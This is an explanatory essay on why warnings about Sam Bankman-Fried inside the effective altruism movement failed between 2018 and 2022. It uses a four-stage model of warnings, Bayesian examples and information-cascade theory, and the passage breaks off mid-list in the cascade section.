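# Insularity and reluctance to challenge leaders in mission communities: effective altruism and the FTX case

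## Effective altruism, FTX and the stages at which a warning can fail

Members of groups with a moral mission often keep their doubts about a leader to themselves, or voice them and see nothing change. A mission community is a group whose members share a moral goal and also much of their work, funding and social life, so a quarrel with the leader can put all of these at risk at once. One well-documented case involves effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic and intellectual movement, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who became one of its main funders. Colleagues began warning prominent EA members about him in 2018. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money gone, and a year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud.

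### A movement without members

Effective altruism is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good and the community that has grown up around that project. Effective altruists compare causes that most donors never weigh against each other, such as malaria nets, factory farming and the risk of human extinction, and then commit money or a career to whichever ranks highest.

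One career they have recommended is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. In 2013, Will MacAskill, an Oxford moral philosopher and the movement's best-known public voice, suggested this to Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, according to *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a TIME investigation published before the trial. Bankman-Fried went on to work at Jane Street Capital, a quantitative trading firm.

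Much EA reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives, or a vaccine project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 150 lives and a nine-in-ten chance of saving none. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives, and the project's is 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 0 = 15. A donor who goes by expected value alone therefore picks the project, even though it will probably save no one. The result is very sensitive to the estimates, because if the project's true chance of success is one in twenty, its expected value drops to 7.5 lives and the clinic is the better choice.

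Effective altruism (EA) has no formal membership and does not elect its leaders. Anyone who likes the ideas can attend a meeting and call themselves an effective altruist. Influence went to people who controlled things others wanted, such as grant budgets, jobs or public platforms. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which MacAskill co-founded, ran conferences and an online forum and was part of the charity group Effective Ventures (EV). Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky was then co-chief executive, made grants to EA causes, mostly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

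The same few people had roles in several of these places. MacAskill also chaired the advisory board of the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute, and sat on that of Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking adviser. Tara Mac Aulay was chief executive of CEA before she went into business with Bankman-Fried, and Bankman-Fried sat on CEA's board until 2019. In so small a circle, a complaint about one prominent person would quite likely reach that person's friend or colleague. It might also reach someone with no clear duty to deal with it. A company's board has legal responsibilities toward the company, but a philosopher whose approval can make someone's reputation may hold no position that requires him to hear a complaint or respond to it.

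### Alameda, FTX and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried and Mac Aulay launched Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in the autumn of 2017. They planned to donate half of its profits to EA causes. After a dispute over Bankman-Fried's conduct in April 2018, Mac Aulay and about half the staff left, and he rebuilt the firm with a small group of allies. One of them, Caroline Ellison, later became Alameda's chief executive and eventually testified at his trial.

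In the spring of 2019, while still running Alameda, Bankman-Fried started FTX. Understanding the fraud requires knowing how the two businesses differed. Alameda was a trading firm, which bets with its own capital and with money that lenders have knowingly lent it. FTX was an exchange, where customers deposit money and coins to trade with one another. The exchange holds those deposits, but they still belong to the customers. An exchange that does not use its customers' deposits can repay everyone, even if they all withdraw on the same day.

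Bankman-Fried reassured customers while transferring billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying business records to hide the transactions, according to AP's (2026) summary of the appeal court's reading of the evidence. Prosecutors said that the fraud began in 2019 and that more than $8 billion of customer money went to cover Alameda's deficits. Some of the money paid for real estate, political contributions and investments, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). Prosecutors also listed charitable contributions among the uses, which is uncomfortable for a movement that had accepted his gifts.

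Those gifts came largely through the Future Fund, an FTX-financed grantmaker that supported EA causes during 2022. Nick Beckstead, another moral philosopher from the movement's leading circle, ran it. The fund lasted less than a year. In early November 2022, after press reports had cast doubt on Alameda's finances, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. The exchange could not pay them all, so it stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. John Ray, who took over FTX to manage the bankruptcy, told Congress that he had never in his career seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls".

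### The conviction and the appeals

On 2 November 2023 the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts, and each juror confirmed the verdict individually (transcript in Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, *Verdict Proceedings*). The charges ranged from wire fraud to money laundering. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

On 28 April 2026, Kaplan rejected Bankman-Fried's self-written motion for a new trial and refused to let him withdraw it, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). In June, Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon. Days later, on 12 June, a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld his conviction, Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) reported. It also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion, according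 to the case summary in ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the forfeiture is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would have got their money back in time. FTX's investments did include a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and the newsletter writer Molly White notes that gains on some of them after the collapse helped substantially to repay customers. But customers had not agreed to take that risk, and the appeals court held that whether the investments paid off made no difference. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the judges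 as writing that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money".

The fraud is very well established, but the history of the warnings is less certain, because the trial did not depend on who had told whom what in 2018. TIME's reporters used documents from the period and interviews with seven people, several of whom spoke anonymously for fear of professional retribution or of becoming entangled in the case. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an independent investigation then under way, and Karnofsky did not respond to a list of questions. Nobody had alleged criminal behaviour by the movement's leaders, and the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 did not say that they had reported a specific crime.

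### Insularity, voice and whistleblowing

Insularity means relying on insiders for information, judgement, jobs and friendship, and giving little weight to outsiders. Early Alameda is a fair example. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer there, told TIME that almost everyone who joined early was an effective altruist and that the firm recruited people on that basis. The starting capital also came from insiders. Luke Ding, a former currency trader and EA donor, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

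This had obvious advantages. Some of those involved thought that raising a similar amount elsewhere would have taken months, and on worse terms. An outside lender would probably have asked harder questions before lending $110 million. But insularity cannot fully explain what followed, since professional investors with no tie to effective altruism later put large sums into FTX. It did affect whom a worried employee might turn to, because the firm's backers, its staff, the intended recipients of its profits and the people whose opinion of Bankman-Fried counted most all belonged to one community.

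Voice means raising a concern with people who could act on it, inside or outside the group. Whistleblowing is narrower. It means a member or former member disclosing wrongdoing to someone able to stop it. An employee who tells the chief executive that the accounts are a mess has used voice, but few people would call that whistleblowing. Someone who resigns without giving a reason, or who complains only to friends, has done neither. Members of a community can therefore talk a lot about a person but rarely raise their concerns with anyone who could act. According to TIME, Bankman-Fried's behaviour was an open secret among EA leaders by the end of 2018, but nobody may have taken responsibility for dealing with it.

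It is arguable whether the 2018 warnings count as whistleblowing, because it is unclear whether the people warned were "able to stop it". Bankman-Fried controlled Alameda, so neither MacAskill nor Karnofsky could have dismissed him. But leaders of the movement could decline to vouch for him, press for his removal from CEA's board, or tell other people what they had heard. These steps would not necessarily have prevented a fraud at a company that did not yet exist, but they could have changed how closely effective altruists tied their money and reputation to him.

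### Four stages

For a warning to do any good, four things have to happen:

1. Someone notices a problem.
2. That person believes it is serious.
3. He or she tells someone who can act.
4. The person who hears it acts.

Whether people notice a problem depends mostly on what their position lets them see. Alameda's first employees could see how the firm kept its books. Four years later, a researcher living on a Future Fund grant could see a generous donor and some flattering press coverage, and more courage would not have helped them notice anything wrong.

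A warning is harder to believe at the time than it seems in hindsight. Careless accounting at a six-month-old firm might be the start of a crime or typical of firms that young, so a person can see every relevant fact and still attribute it to the ordinary chaos of a start-up. Even the early employees who thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest told TIME that they had not foreseen a fraud on this scale, and one of them said there had been no "smoking gun".

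Speaking up has risks, which usually fall on the person who does it. One early Alameda employee saw the behaviour and kept quiet. The employee later explained that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement, strengthened by his friendship with MacAskill, discouraged people from speaking against him, especially if they hoped to work for EA organisations later. Mac Aulay and others at the firm did speak up during the same months, so it is hard to argue that the culture simply forbade criticism.

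To act on a warning, the listener must also understand the problem and decide that it is serious, with less evidence than the person who saw it and perhaps with more to lose. Acting need not mean taking the accuser's side, since warnings can be mistaken and some are malicious. A listener who has someone independent examine the accounts has acted, even if the accused is then cleared. Merely nodding, or calling the matter a personal quarrel without checking, does not count as acting.

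A warning can fail because nobody gives it or because nobody acts on it, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. People who are afraid to speak may need a confidential channel, protection against retaliation, or a source of income that the leader's friends do not control. These measures do not help when the person who receives the warning depends on the leader's money or has trusted him for years. That problem calls for a recipient with no stake in the result and a rule that requires the recipient to investigate complaints and record the outcome.

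Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the people who see a serious problem report it, and that recipients act on one report in ten. One problem in twenty then gets a response. A hotline that got everyone to report would raise this to one in ten. If reporting stayed the same but recipients acted on half of the reports, one problem in four would get a response. With other starting numbers the hotline would help more, so a community that wants to improve has to find out first at which stage its warnings fail.

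That can be difficult to establish, because each of the two failures can lead to the other. People who see a colleague speak up, get nowhere and suffer for it may sensibly decide to say nothing the next time. An investigator may later blame their silence on timidity, when the cause was how others had responded to the earlier warning. Mac Aulay, who had perhaps complained the loudest about Bankman-Fried, withdrew from the movement after 2018, while he stayed in it and grew rich.

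## The warnings about Bankman-Fried from 2018 to 2022

Within a few months, Alameda's early staff had completed the first three stages by noticing problems, judging them serious and telling people who could act. Later events are harder to establish because only a few of the claims about them are based on documents from the time, and some rely on a single anonymous source.

### The confrontation of April 2018

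Early staff at Alameda wanted formal systems for risk, compliance and accounting, but Bankman-Fried dismissed the idea because he thought such controls would slow the firm's trading, according to Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. Alameda kept its trading capital and its running costs in one pool. Its algorithm placed so many rapid trades that some employees feared the firm could not keep track of them. Former staff said that poor records delayed a series of transfers of the cryptocurrency XRP, which cost several million dollars.

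Bankman-Fried accepted much of this. In documents dated 2018, which the Journal's reporters saw, he wrote that "no one was ultimately making sure that our trading and accounting were OK". He added that the firm had dealt with the problems in March, a few weeks before the break. Both sides agree that the books had been bad, but they disagree about whether he was careless or dishonest. By April, many of his colleagues had decided that he was dishonest.

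Early that month, four executives called him to a conference room in Alameda's new offices in Berkeley, California. In their planning document for the meeting, which TIME reporters read, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of knowingly violating agreements, particularly with creditors. They wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They also wrote that he was misreporting numbers, failing to tell investors about poor performance, and had inflated the expected value of trading on additional exchanges. They said that most employees thought him negligent and unethical, and that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone.

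This is probably the best evidence in the affair. The executives wrote it more than four years before the collapse, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. But they were trying to remove him from the company and had good reason to put their case strongly. TIME points out that some of the wording echoes the US criminal code. They may have suspected a crime, or only expected a legal fight.

Mac Aulay and the rest of the management team offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to quit if he refused. Fox Business, citing his own documents, reported that the offer was $1 million. He sat in silence, left the room, and refused the next day. The four managers resigned, and roughly half of the firm's 30 employees left too. Mac Aulay, an Australian, had to leave the country soon after because her visa depended on her job.

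In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023), Ben West, who quit Alameda after about three months, judged Bankman-Fried less harshly than some others who had left. He still thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their one-to-one meetings, and he agreed with the others about the accounting. But he questioned their account of the firm's ownership. Early executives believed that Bankman-Fried had gone back on a deal that would have given him 40% of the firm, and two people told TIME that he had registered himself as sole owner. West was more than 80% confident that the truth was more complicated, though he did not know what had happened. He was happy with how he had been treated himself. Alameda paid him the value of his shares in cash, even though he left before anyone had signed papers for them.

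Bankman-Fried gave the Journal a different explanation in 2022, saying that the staff had left because of personal disputes and their own lack of productivity.

### Warnings to the movement's leaders

Mac Aulay and others took their concerns about Bankman-Fried to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it, according to four people who spoke to TIME. Mac Aulay's concerns were about his honesty, his manoeuvres to own the whole company, and what she considered inappropriate relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill personally during 2018 and 2019, according to interviews and emails cited by TIME.

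Others talked to friends and fellow members. One early Alameda employee remembered telling effective altruists not to trust Bankman-Fried or associate with him, according to the New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* (2022). It is unclear whether any of those listeners had the power to act on the warning.

Karnofsky has since confirmed part of the story. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a July 2024 post on the movement's online forum, quotes him as saying that some of the people who had left told him what had gone wrong. He saw reasons to imagine "low-integrity behavior", but did not think he knew enough to expect what happened or to go around denouncing Bankman-Fried. He now finds some of that regrettable. His statement deserves weight because he had little to gain by making it. It also explains some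 of the inaction, since he seems to have thought that the alternative to doing nothing was to denounce Bankman-Fried publicly. He could also have asked someone to investigate quietly.

TIME's sources said that leaders treated the complaints as ordinary start-up squabbles or as one person's word against another's. Bouscal, the former software engineer, found this hard to understand, because every other long-standing effective altruist involved had left over the same concerns. Leaders may also have given the complaints less weight because they came from Mac Aulay. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted her because of internal politics during her time at CEA. This person still thought that MacAskill and Beckstead had significant evidence that Bankman-Fried "was not ethically good", and wondered what anyone is supposed to do with such information.

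Fox Business reported that the former employees also spoke to some of Alameda's investors but never went to regulators. That is easier to understand given that Alameda was a fairly small firm trading for a few wealthy backers, and no ordinary savers stood to lose. Some of those backers withdrew money. Alameda's assets fell from more than $100 million early in 2018 to about $30 million that spring.

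Alexander Pack, an investor from outside the movement, had a harder time finding out about the trouble at Alameda. He told Fortune (2022) that the firm had lost around $15 million through a series of trading errors. He had to ask questions, and some months passed before its executives told him about the losses, which had led several of their colleagues to leave. If TIME's sources are right, leaders of the movement had heard about the trouble from the start, so their closeness to Alameda gave them better information than Pack had, at least in 2018.

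### Bankman-Fried and the CEA board

CEA was better placed than most to act because Bankman-Fried sat on the board of its US subsidiary, but its other ties to him made it harder to judge him impartially. According to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, he had been one of CEA's largest donors while he worked at Jane Street, and he was briefly its director of development just before he founded Alameda.

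Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations in 2018 that Bankman-Fried had engaged in unethical business practices at Alameda, and took no action. Its source for this was one unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions, and CEA's spokesman declined to comment. TIME has firmer evidence that the subject came up. Its reporters read emails between senior figures in the movement, one of whom wrote of having raised worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, who, according to the email, dismissed them as "rumor".

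TIME also reported that CEA carried out an internal investigation in 2019 into its relationship with Alameda, and that MacAskill did part of the work. This report also relies on a single source, a person whom the investigators contacted. Bankman-Fried left the board that year, but no published source reports that he was pushed out because of the investigation.

In his forum post *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill gave another explanation for why Bankman-Fried left CEA's board. He wrote that after the walkout he asked an Alameda investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee with no connection to Alameda later suggested that Bankman-Fried go, because he added neither diversity nor special skills and because CEA now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. Bankman-Fried was also getting busier. CEA decided to start reforming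 its board in mid-2019, and Bankman-Fried agreed to step down.

MacAskill does not mention an investigation in that account. The July 2024 forum post suggests that Semafor and TIME may be describing the same episode, with one of them wrong about the year. Until CEA publishes its records, outsiders cannot tell whether there were one or two inquiries, or what they found. Because Bankman-Fried left quietly during a board reform, someone who looked him up in 2021 would have found no warning, only that he was busy and had once been a trustee.

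### Warnings in confidence

Some people who believed the stories shared them only in secret. After FTX collapsed, a longtime effective altruist wrote on the forum that they had emailed people to warn them about Bankman-Fried. The writer had also gathered a whole team of staff, sworn them to secrecy and told them about "pretty clearly illegal things" he had supposedly done. The New Yorker quoted the post but did not date the meeting. The writer admitted that this was all unconfirmed rumour from people who had asked for confidentiality, but found it convincing enough to tell the team to avoid doing business with Bankman-Fried.

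That precaution protected one organisation but could not help anyone who had not been in the room. Because the staff had promised to keep quiet, they could not easily find out whether other people had heard the same thing. The writer later thought that "a bunch of people in the EA leadership" could have done something.

The post's mention of rumours of illegality is slightly at odds with TIME's finding that the people who took concerns to EA leaders in 2018 and 2019 did not warn of specific crimes. The rumours may have gone mostly to colleagues and staff, while the leaders heard complaints about character and management, or the writer may have heard the rumours later.

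New worries arose in 2021, when FTX was already huge. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* knew of several people with significant reservations unrelated to the 2018 walkout. Some had heard that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly and buying large amounts of its own tokens to prop up their price. In November 2021 the commenter put the risk that customers would lose funds at 10% a year, then lowered it to 5% in March 2022. That month, forecasters on the public website Metaculus gave a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds over the year.

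The commenter had expected hacks or bad investments and had not thought of fraud. The commenter also misremembered the 10% scenario at first, writing in the reply that customers would keep their money, and corrected this only after checking a log of old predictions, a kind of record that few of the other people in this story have had.

The commenter told one person about all of these concerns, but that person later turned out to have forgotten most of them. Attempts to start other conversations failed because people were busy, not interested, or worried about sharing sensitive information. The commenter thought most of the concerns may never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

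### The Slack message of July 2022

Senior figures in the movement met once a year by invitation and discussed risks to the movement's reputation in a private channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In July 2022 one of them described a conversation in Washington the day before. Someone in government had talked about investigating a person for a crime and then realising that this person was on CEA's board, or perhaps ran effective altruism. The contributor said this was about Bankman-Fried, and added that some circles saw him as a man who regularly broke laws to make money and that his reputation might get "much, much worse".

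The New Yorker quoted these messages at length, and by July 2024 nobody had publicly disputed that they existed. Their basis is much less certain. The magazine could not confirm that there was a federal investigation at the time, and most people in the channel would have found this nearly impossible to check. The official was also wrong about CEA's board, which Bankman-Fried had left three years earlier.

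A participant said there was "surprisingly little engagement" with the warnings, and that most people who replied only thanked the contributor. The next day, a senior person at CEA asked whether to invite Barack Obama to the group's conferences, and MacAskill proposed a discussion moderated by Bankman-Fried. MacAskill later told the magazine that he did not recall seeing the warnings. The participant could not imagine that the group had missed them, but this guess does not prove that any particular person read them.

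The contributor's wording made it easy for readers to agree and still do nothing. It made the matter sound like a public-relations problem, although a crime at an exchange might have victims. The contributor also assumed that people working full-time on PR already knew and were dealing with it. The July 2024 post, which called for an outside inquiry, complained that no leader had yet said who saw the message or what anyone did about it.

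MacAskill had a doubt of his own that September, which he described in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). On a visit to the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, he heard from the financial writer Michael Lewis that Bankman-Fried was trying to raise money in the Middle East. This struck him as odd, so he asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no. Singh later pleaded guilty, though MacAskill is unsure how much Singh knew when they spoke. The story rests on MacAskill's word. If it is accurate, he asked the right question, but he asked an insider and had no way to check the answer.

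### Where MacAskill's account and TIME's conflict

MacAskill did not answer TIME's reporting in any detail until April 2024, when the podcast and the forum post came out. He blamed the delay on legal advice and on the law firm Mintz, which was investigating for EV and strongly opposed his speaking publicly. By then he was recalling conversations from about six years earlier. On the podcast he dated Alameda's founding to the end of 2016 and the dispute there to 2017, both roughly a year too early, so his memory for dates may be unreliable.

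The most important disagreement is whether the complaints concerned ethics or only management. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill described a "management dispute". He remembered former staff calling Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and too inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. TIME's sources remembered much more serious complaints, about lying and broken promises.

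Good evidence suggests that ethics was part of the quarrel. Ethical concerns appear throughout the planning document, and Semafor reported that Mac Aulay wrote on Twitter in November 2022 that she had left partly over "risk management and business ethics". This does not prove what she told MacAskill. He showed a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate. That supports his account, but they may not have known what he and Mac Aulay discussed.

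In practice the two kinds of complaint overlap. Keeping all the money in one pool is sloppy bookkeeping if a firm trades its own capital, but it misleads lenders if the firm has told them their money is separate. After reading MacAskill's post, one of the people who resigned looked up the agenda of the April 2018 meeting. It did not list the charge, popular by the time this person checked, that Bankman-Fried had hidden from investors a misplaced transfer of about $4 million. Still, this person was not sure that "benign management dispute" was a fair description.

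Both accounts of the complaints could be literally true if MacAskill heard more than he listed. As the July 2024 post notes, he had not claimed that nobody raised ethical concerns with him. The accounts of Bankman-Fried's relationships are much harder to reconcile. TIME's sources said people repeatedly told MacAskill and Beckstead about inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. On Clearer Thinking, MacAskill said he had not heard this in connection with the walkout. He said he knew Bankman-Fried had dated one person at early Alameda, but nobody had told him anything was wrong with it.

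The accounts also differ on when MacAskill heard about the dispute. He wrote that he learned of it only afterwards. TIME reported that the warnings to the three leaders began in the weeks before the April confrontation, but did not say what each leader heard or when. Both accounts could be true if the earliest warnings went to Beckstead or Karnofsky. The timing matters because a leader who knew beforehand might have tried to mediate before half the firm walked out. It matters less for the CEA board, since by his own account MacAskill knew about the dispute when he asked the investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave.

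The last dispute is about a telephone call between MacAskill and Mac Aulay. Bouscal told TIME that she was with Mac Aulay in Stockholm airport during the call, in late 2018, and spoke to her immediately afterwards. "Will basically threatened Tara," Bouscal said, adding that he had taken Bankman-Fried's side. Bouscal was not part of the conversation, and TIME disclosed that she is a close friend of Mac Aulay and once dated her.

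MacAskill said on the podcast that he had no memory of threatening anyone, and that he contacted the person after reading the article. He said the original conversation had been heated, but that she did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He also remembered it as being about something other than Alameda. His account of her view is also second-hand, and an influential person can make someone feel threatened without meaning to.

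Mac Aulay could settle much of this, but neither article quotes her on the call. So it is still unclear whether MacAskill threatened her, what they were discussing, when he first heard about the dispute, and whether anyone told him about the alleged relationships. The evidence that former colleagues made ethical complaints to leaders of the movement is much stronger, because TIME had several sources and Karnofsky has acknowledged hearing something of the kind.

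None of these disputes is about whether the leaders knew of the fraud. Nobody had accused them of a crime, and even the early critics had no proof of one and did not foresee what happened at FTX.

### Where each warning stopped

The table places the warnings on the four stages of noticing, believing, telling and acting.

| Date | Who raised the concern, and with whom | Evidence | Where it stopped |
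|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Four executives, with Bankman-Fried himself | Planning document seen by TIME | Stage 4: he refused to resign |
| 2018–2019 | Mac Aulay and others, with MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky | TIME's interviews and emails; Karnofsky's own statement | Stage 4: no independent check that anyone has made public |
| 2018 or 2019 | Unknown people, with CEA's trustees | One unnamed source each for Semafor and TIME | Stage 4: he left the board, with no public warning |
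| Undated | A longtime member, with staff under secrecy | Forum post in the New Yorker | Stage 3: the staff could protect only their own organisation |
| Late 2021 | A forum commenter, with one other person | The commenter's later statement | Stage 3 or 4: the listener forgot most of it |
| July 2022 | A contributor, with the leaders' Slack channel | Messages in the New Yorker | Stage 4: thanks, and no known follow-up |
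| September 2022 | MacAskill, with Singh | MacAskill on Clearer Thinking | Stage 2: Singh reassured him |

Most of these warnings reached stage three or four, so some people did dare to speak. But the table is biased toward them, because people who noticed a problem and kept quiet would usually leave no trace. The Alameda employee who stayed silent and later talked to TIME is a rare exception. There may have been many others, and the table cannot show whether fear stopped more warnings than indifference did.

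The information was scattered. Alameda's former staff knew about the bad books and the alleged lies. A longtime member had heard rumours of illegality, other people were worried that FTX was buying up its own tokens, and by July 2022 people in the Slack channel had heard of a possible investigation. No published account identifies anyone who had put all of this together. Together, these warnings would not have proved that Alameda was taking customers' deposits, but they would have been a strong reason to ask FTX hard questions before tying the movement to it.

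Nobody clearly had the job of asking questions about Bankman-Fried. One commenter on MacAskill's post had taken some concerns to CEA's community health team, assuming that it was responsible, and found it under-resourced. Another replied that the team normally dealt with interpersonal problems and could not have judged whether a business was sound. Others pointed to Beckstead, who had long experience of grantmaking but had become president of the FTX Foundation in November 2021 and so worked for the donor.

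MacAskill came to think that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped only a little. Knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped much more, he wrote, as it had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. A prospective partner could have asked about all three without knowing what had happened in Berkeley in 2018.

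## How FTX's success discredited the early critics

The people who walked out of Alameda in April 2018 expected the firm to fail. Within four years, Alameda and FTX had made Bankman-Fried a billionaire many times over, and some of his critics decided that they had misjudged him. This change of mind is the main alternative to fear as an explanation for why people kept quiet. If this explanation is right, many warnings stopped at the second stage, belief, and a confidential hotline would do little because these people no longer thought they had anything to report.

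### The critics change their minds

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that during 2022, former Alameda employees, investors and advisers with old grievances against Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, took its grants or helped to award them. Others traded on FTX, and some kept a significant fraction of their net worth there. People with job offers from the FTX Foundation asked early leavers for advice, and as far as MacAskill knows, none of the leavers advised against going. Shortly after the collapse, one of the central figures among the leavers, who had "probably the most animosity" towards Bankman-Fried, wrote to MacAskill that they were as surprised as anyone and had also started trading on FTX.

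Another former employee gave the fullest account, in a March 2023 comment on a private document, which MacAskill later published with permission. In 2018 the writer had thought that Alameda would collapse and that FTX was a bad idea. Bankman-Fried then "comprehensively won on our biggest concrete disagreements", and the writer "had just conceded epistemic defeat". Until FTX collapsed, the writer would have told anyone thinking of joining him, pretty freely, that he was miserable to work under, but not obviously more so than other successful businesspeople. The writer thought former staff had old knowledge, which they had usually presented with gloomy predictions that seemed to have proved false. The writer rejected the idea that they knew of current misconduct and were afraid to share it.

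The commenter huw called MacAskill's evidence "completely meaningless", because anyone who stayed close to FTX also stayed close to its money. This is a good objection when applied to grants, but much weaker when applied to savings. Leaving a large share of one's wealth on an exchange wins no favour with a grantmaker, and few people would do it if they suspected the exchange of theft. A trader might knowingly accept some risk in return for a good market, but probably not with so much of their wealth.

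But MacAskill gave no numbers. About 15 people left Alameda in 2018, and three or four of them could account for everything on his list. The statements he quoted also date from after the collapse, when anyone who admitted they had stayed suspicious would have had to explain why they kept quiet.

The bigger problem is that FTX's success cannot explain why the movement's leaders did so little in 2018, because FTX did not open until the following year. Alameda was losing money in the spring of 2018, which should, if anything, have made the critics more believable. MacAskill says that at the time he agreed with the people who had left Alameda that it had been a folly and was going to fail. That explanation fits late 2021 and 2022 much better, when MacAskill and others were deciding whether to work with Bankman-Fried's foundation.

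### What a failed forecast does to an accusation

The critics had said that Bankman-Fried would ruin the firm and that he was dishonest. By 2021 the prediction of ruin looked wrong. We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much this should have weakened the claim that he was dishonest.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 of 100 leaders are dishonest, and that former colleagues accuse 9 of those 10 of lying, along with 9 of the 90 honest leaders. An accusation is then nine times more likely if a leader is dishonest. Half of the 18 accused leaders are dishonest, so an accusation raises the chance that a leader is dishonest from 10% to 50%.

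Now suppose the same colleagues also predicted that the company would fail, but it prospers. A listener trusts them less and decides that people like them would accuse 27 of the 90 honest leaders. Their accusation is now only three times as likely if the leader is dishonest as if the leader is honest. Of the 36 accused leaders, 9 are dishonest, or 25%. Even after discounting the critics heavily, the listener should still be two and a half times as suspicious as before they spoke.

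To get back to 10%, the listener would have to treat the testimony as worthless or find separate evidence of honesty. MacAskill thought that Bankman-Fried might have learned lessons and matured since 2018. If one dishonest leader in five reforms, the 25% chance of dishonesty falls to 20%. For FTX's success to lower it from 20% to 10%, such success would have to be about twice as likely for an honest leader as for a dishonest one.

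FTX's success was strong evidence of Bankman-Fried's competence, because incompetent people rarely build a huge exchange, but weak evidence of his honesty, because dishonest people also get rich, sometimes by deceiving others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in its *Complaint* (2022) that he was defrauding both investors and customers from at least May 2019, about when FTX opened. If that is right, FTX never had a period of honest success. The complaint also alleges that investors bought their stakes believing that FTX had appropriate controls, so by this account the funding rounds that impressed onlookers were partly a result of the deception.

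MacAskill has since made a similar point, drawing on Eugene Soltes, a professor who interviewed white-collar criminals. In a passage that a commenter quoted under spencerg's *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (2024), MacAskill said that typical frauds come from successful, admired people, and mentioned that Bernie Madoff had chaired NASDAQ. This shows that success does not rule out fraud, but not that successful people are especially likely to commit it, because Soltes started with criminals, and people seldom get the chance to steal billions unless others already admire them.

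How much FTX's success should have discredited the critics depends on what they had said. The firm's survival counted against a forecast that Bankman-Fried's recklessness would make it fail. It did not count against a claim that he had misreported the numbers, because that concerned something that had already happened. A critic who misjudged the cryptocurrency market could still be a good witness to what was in the books. The former employee who conceded defeat had lost an argument about business strategy, which was no reason for anyone to withdraw a charge of lying.

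The four executives who confronted Bankman-Fried had worked together and written their case together, so a listener should not treat them as four independent witnesses and multiply the odds by nine for each one.

### Information cascades

Few people work through this sort of arithmetic. Most look at what others are doing, which is often sensible, since others may know something they don't. But even if everyone reasons perfectly, this can lead to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and stop adding what they privately know. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes one of the first economic models of such cascades.

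In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not. They can see what earlier people chose, but not the clues behind those choices. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose people are deciding whether to put money on an exchange that is in fact unsafe, and each clue is right three times in four. The names below come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021).

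1. Ann's clue is favourable, by bad luck, and she deposits her money.
2. Bob's clue is unfavourable. He infers from Ann's deposit that hers was favourable, so the two cancel out. He tosses a coin and deposits.
3. Carol's clue is unfavourable too. But she sees two deposits, and infers that Ann's clue was favourable and that Bob's probably was. She puts the chance that the exchange is safe at 58%, and deposits.
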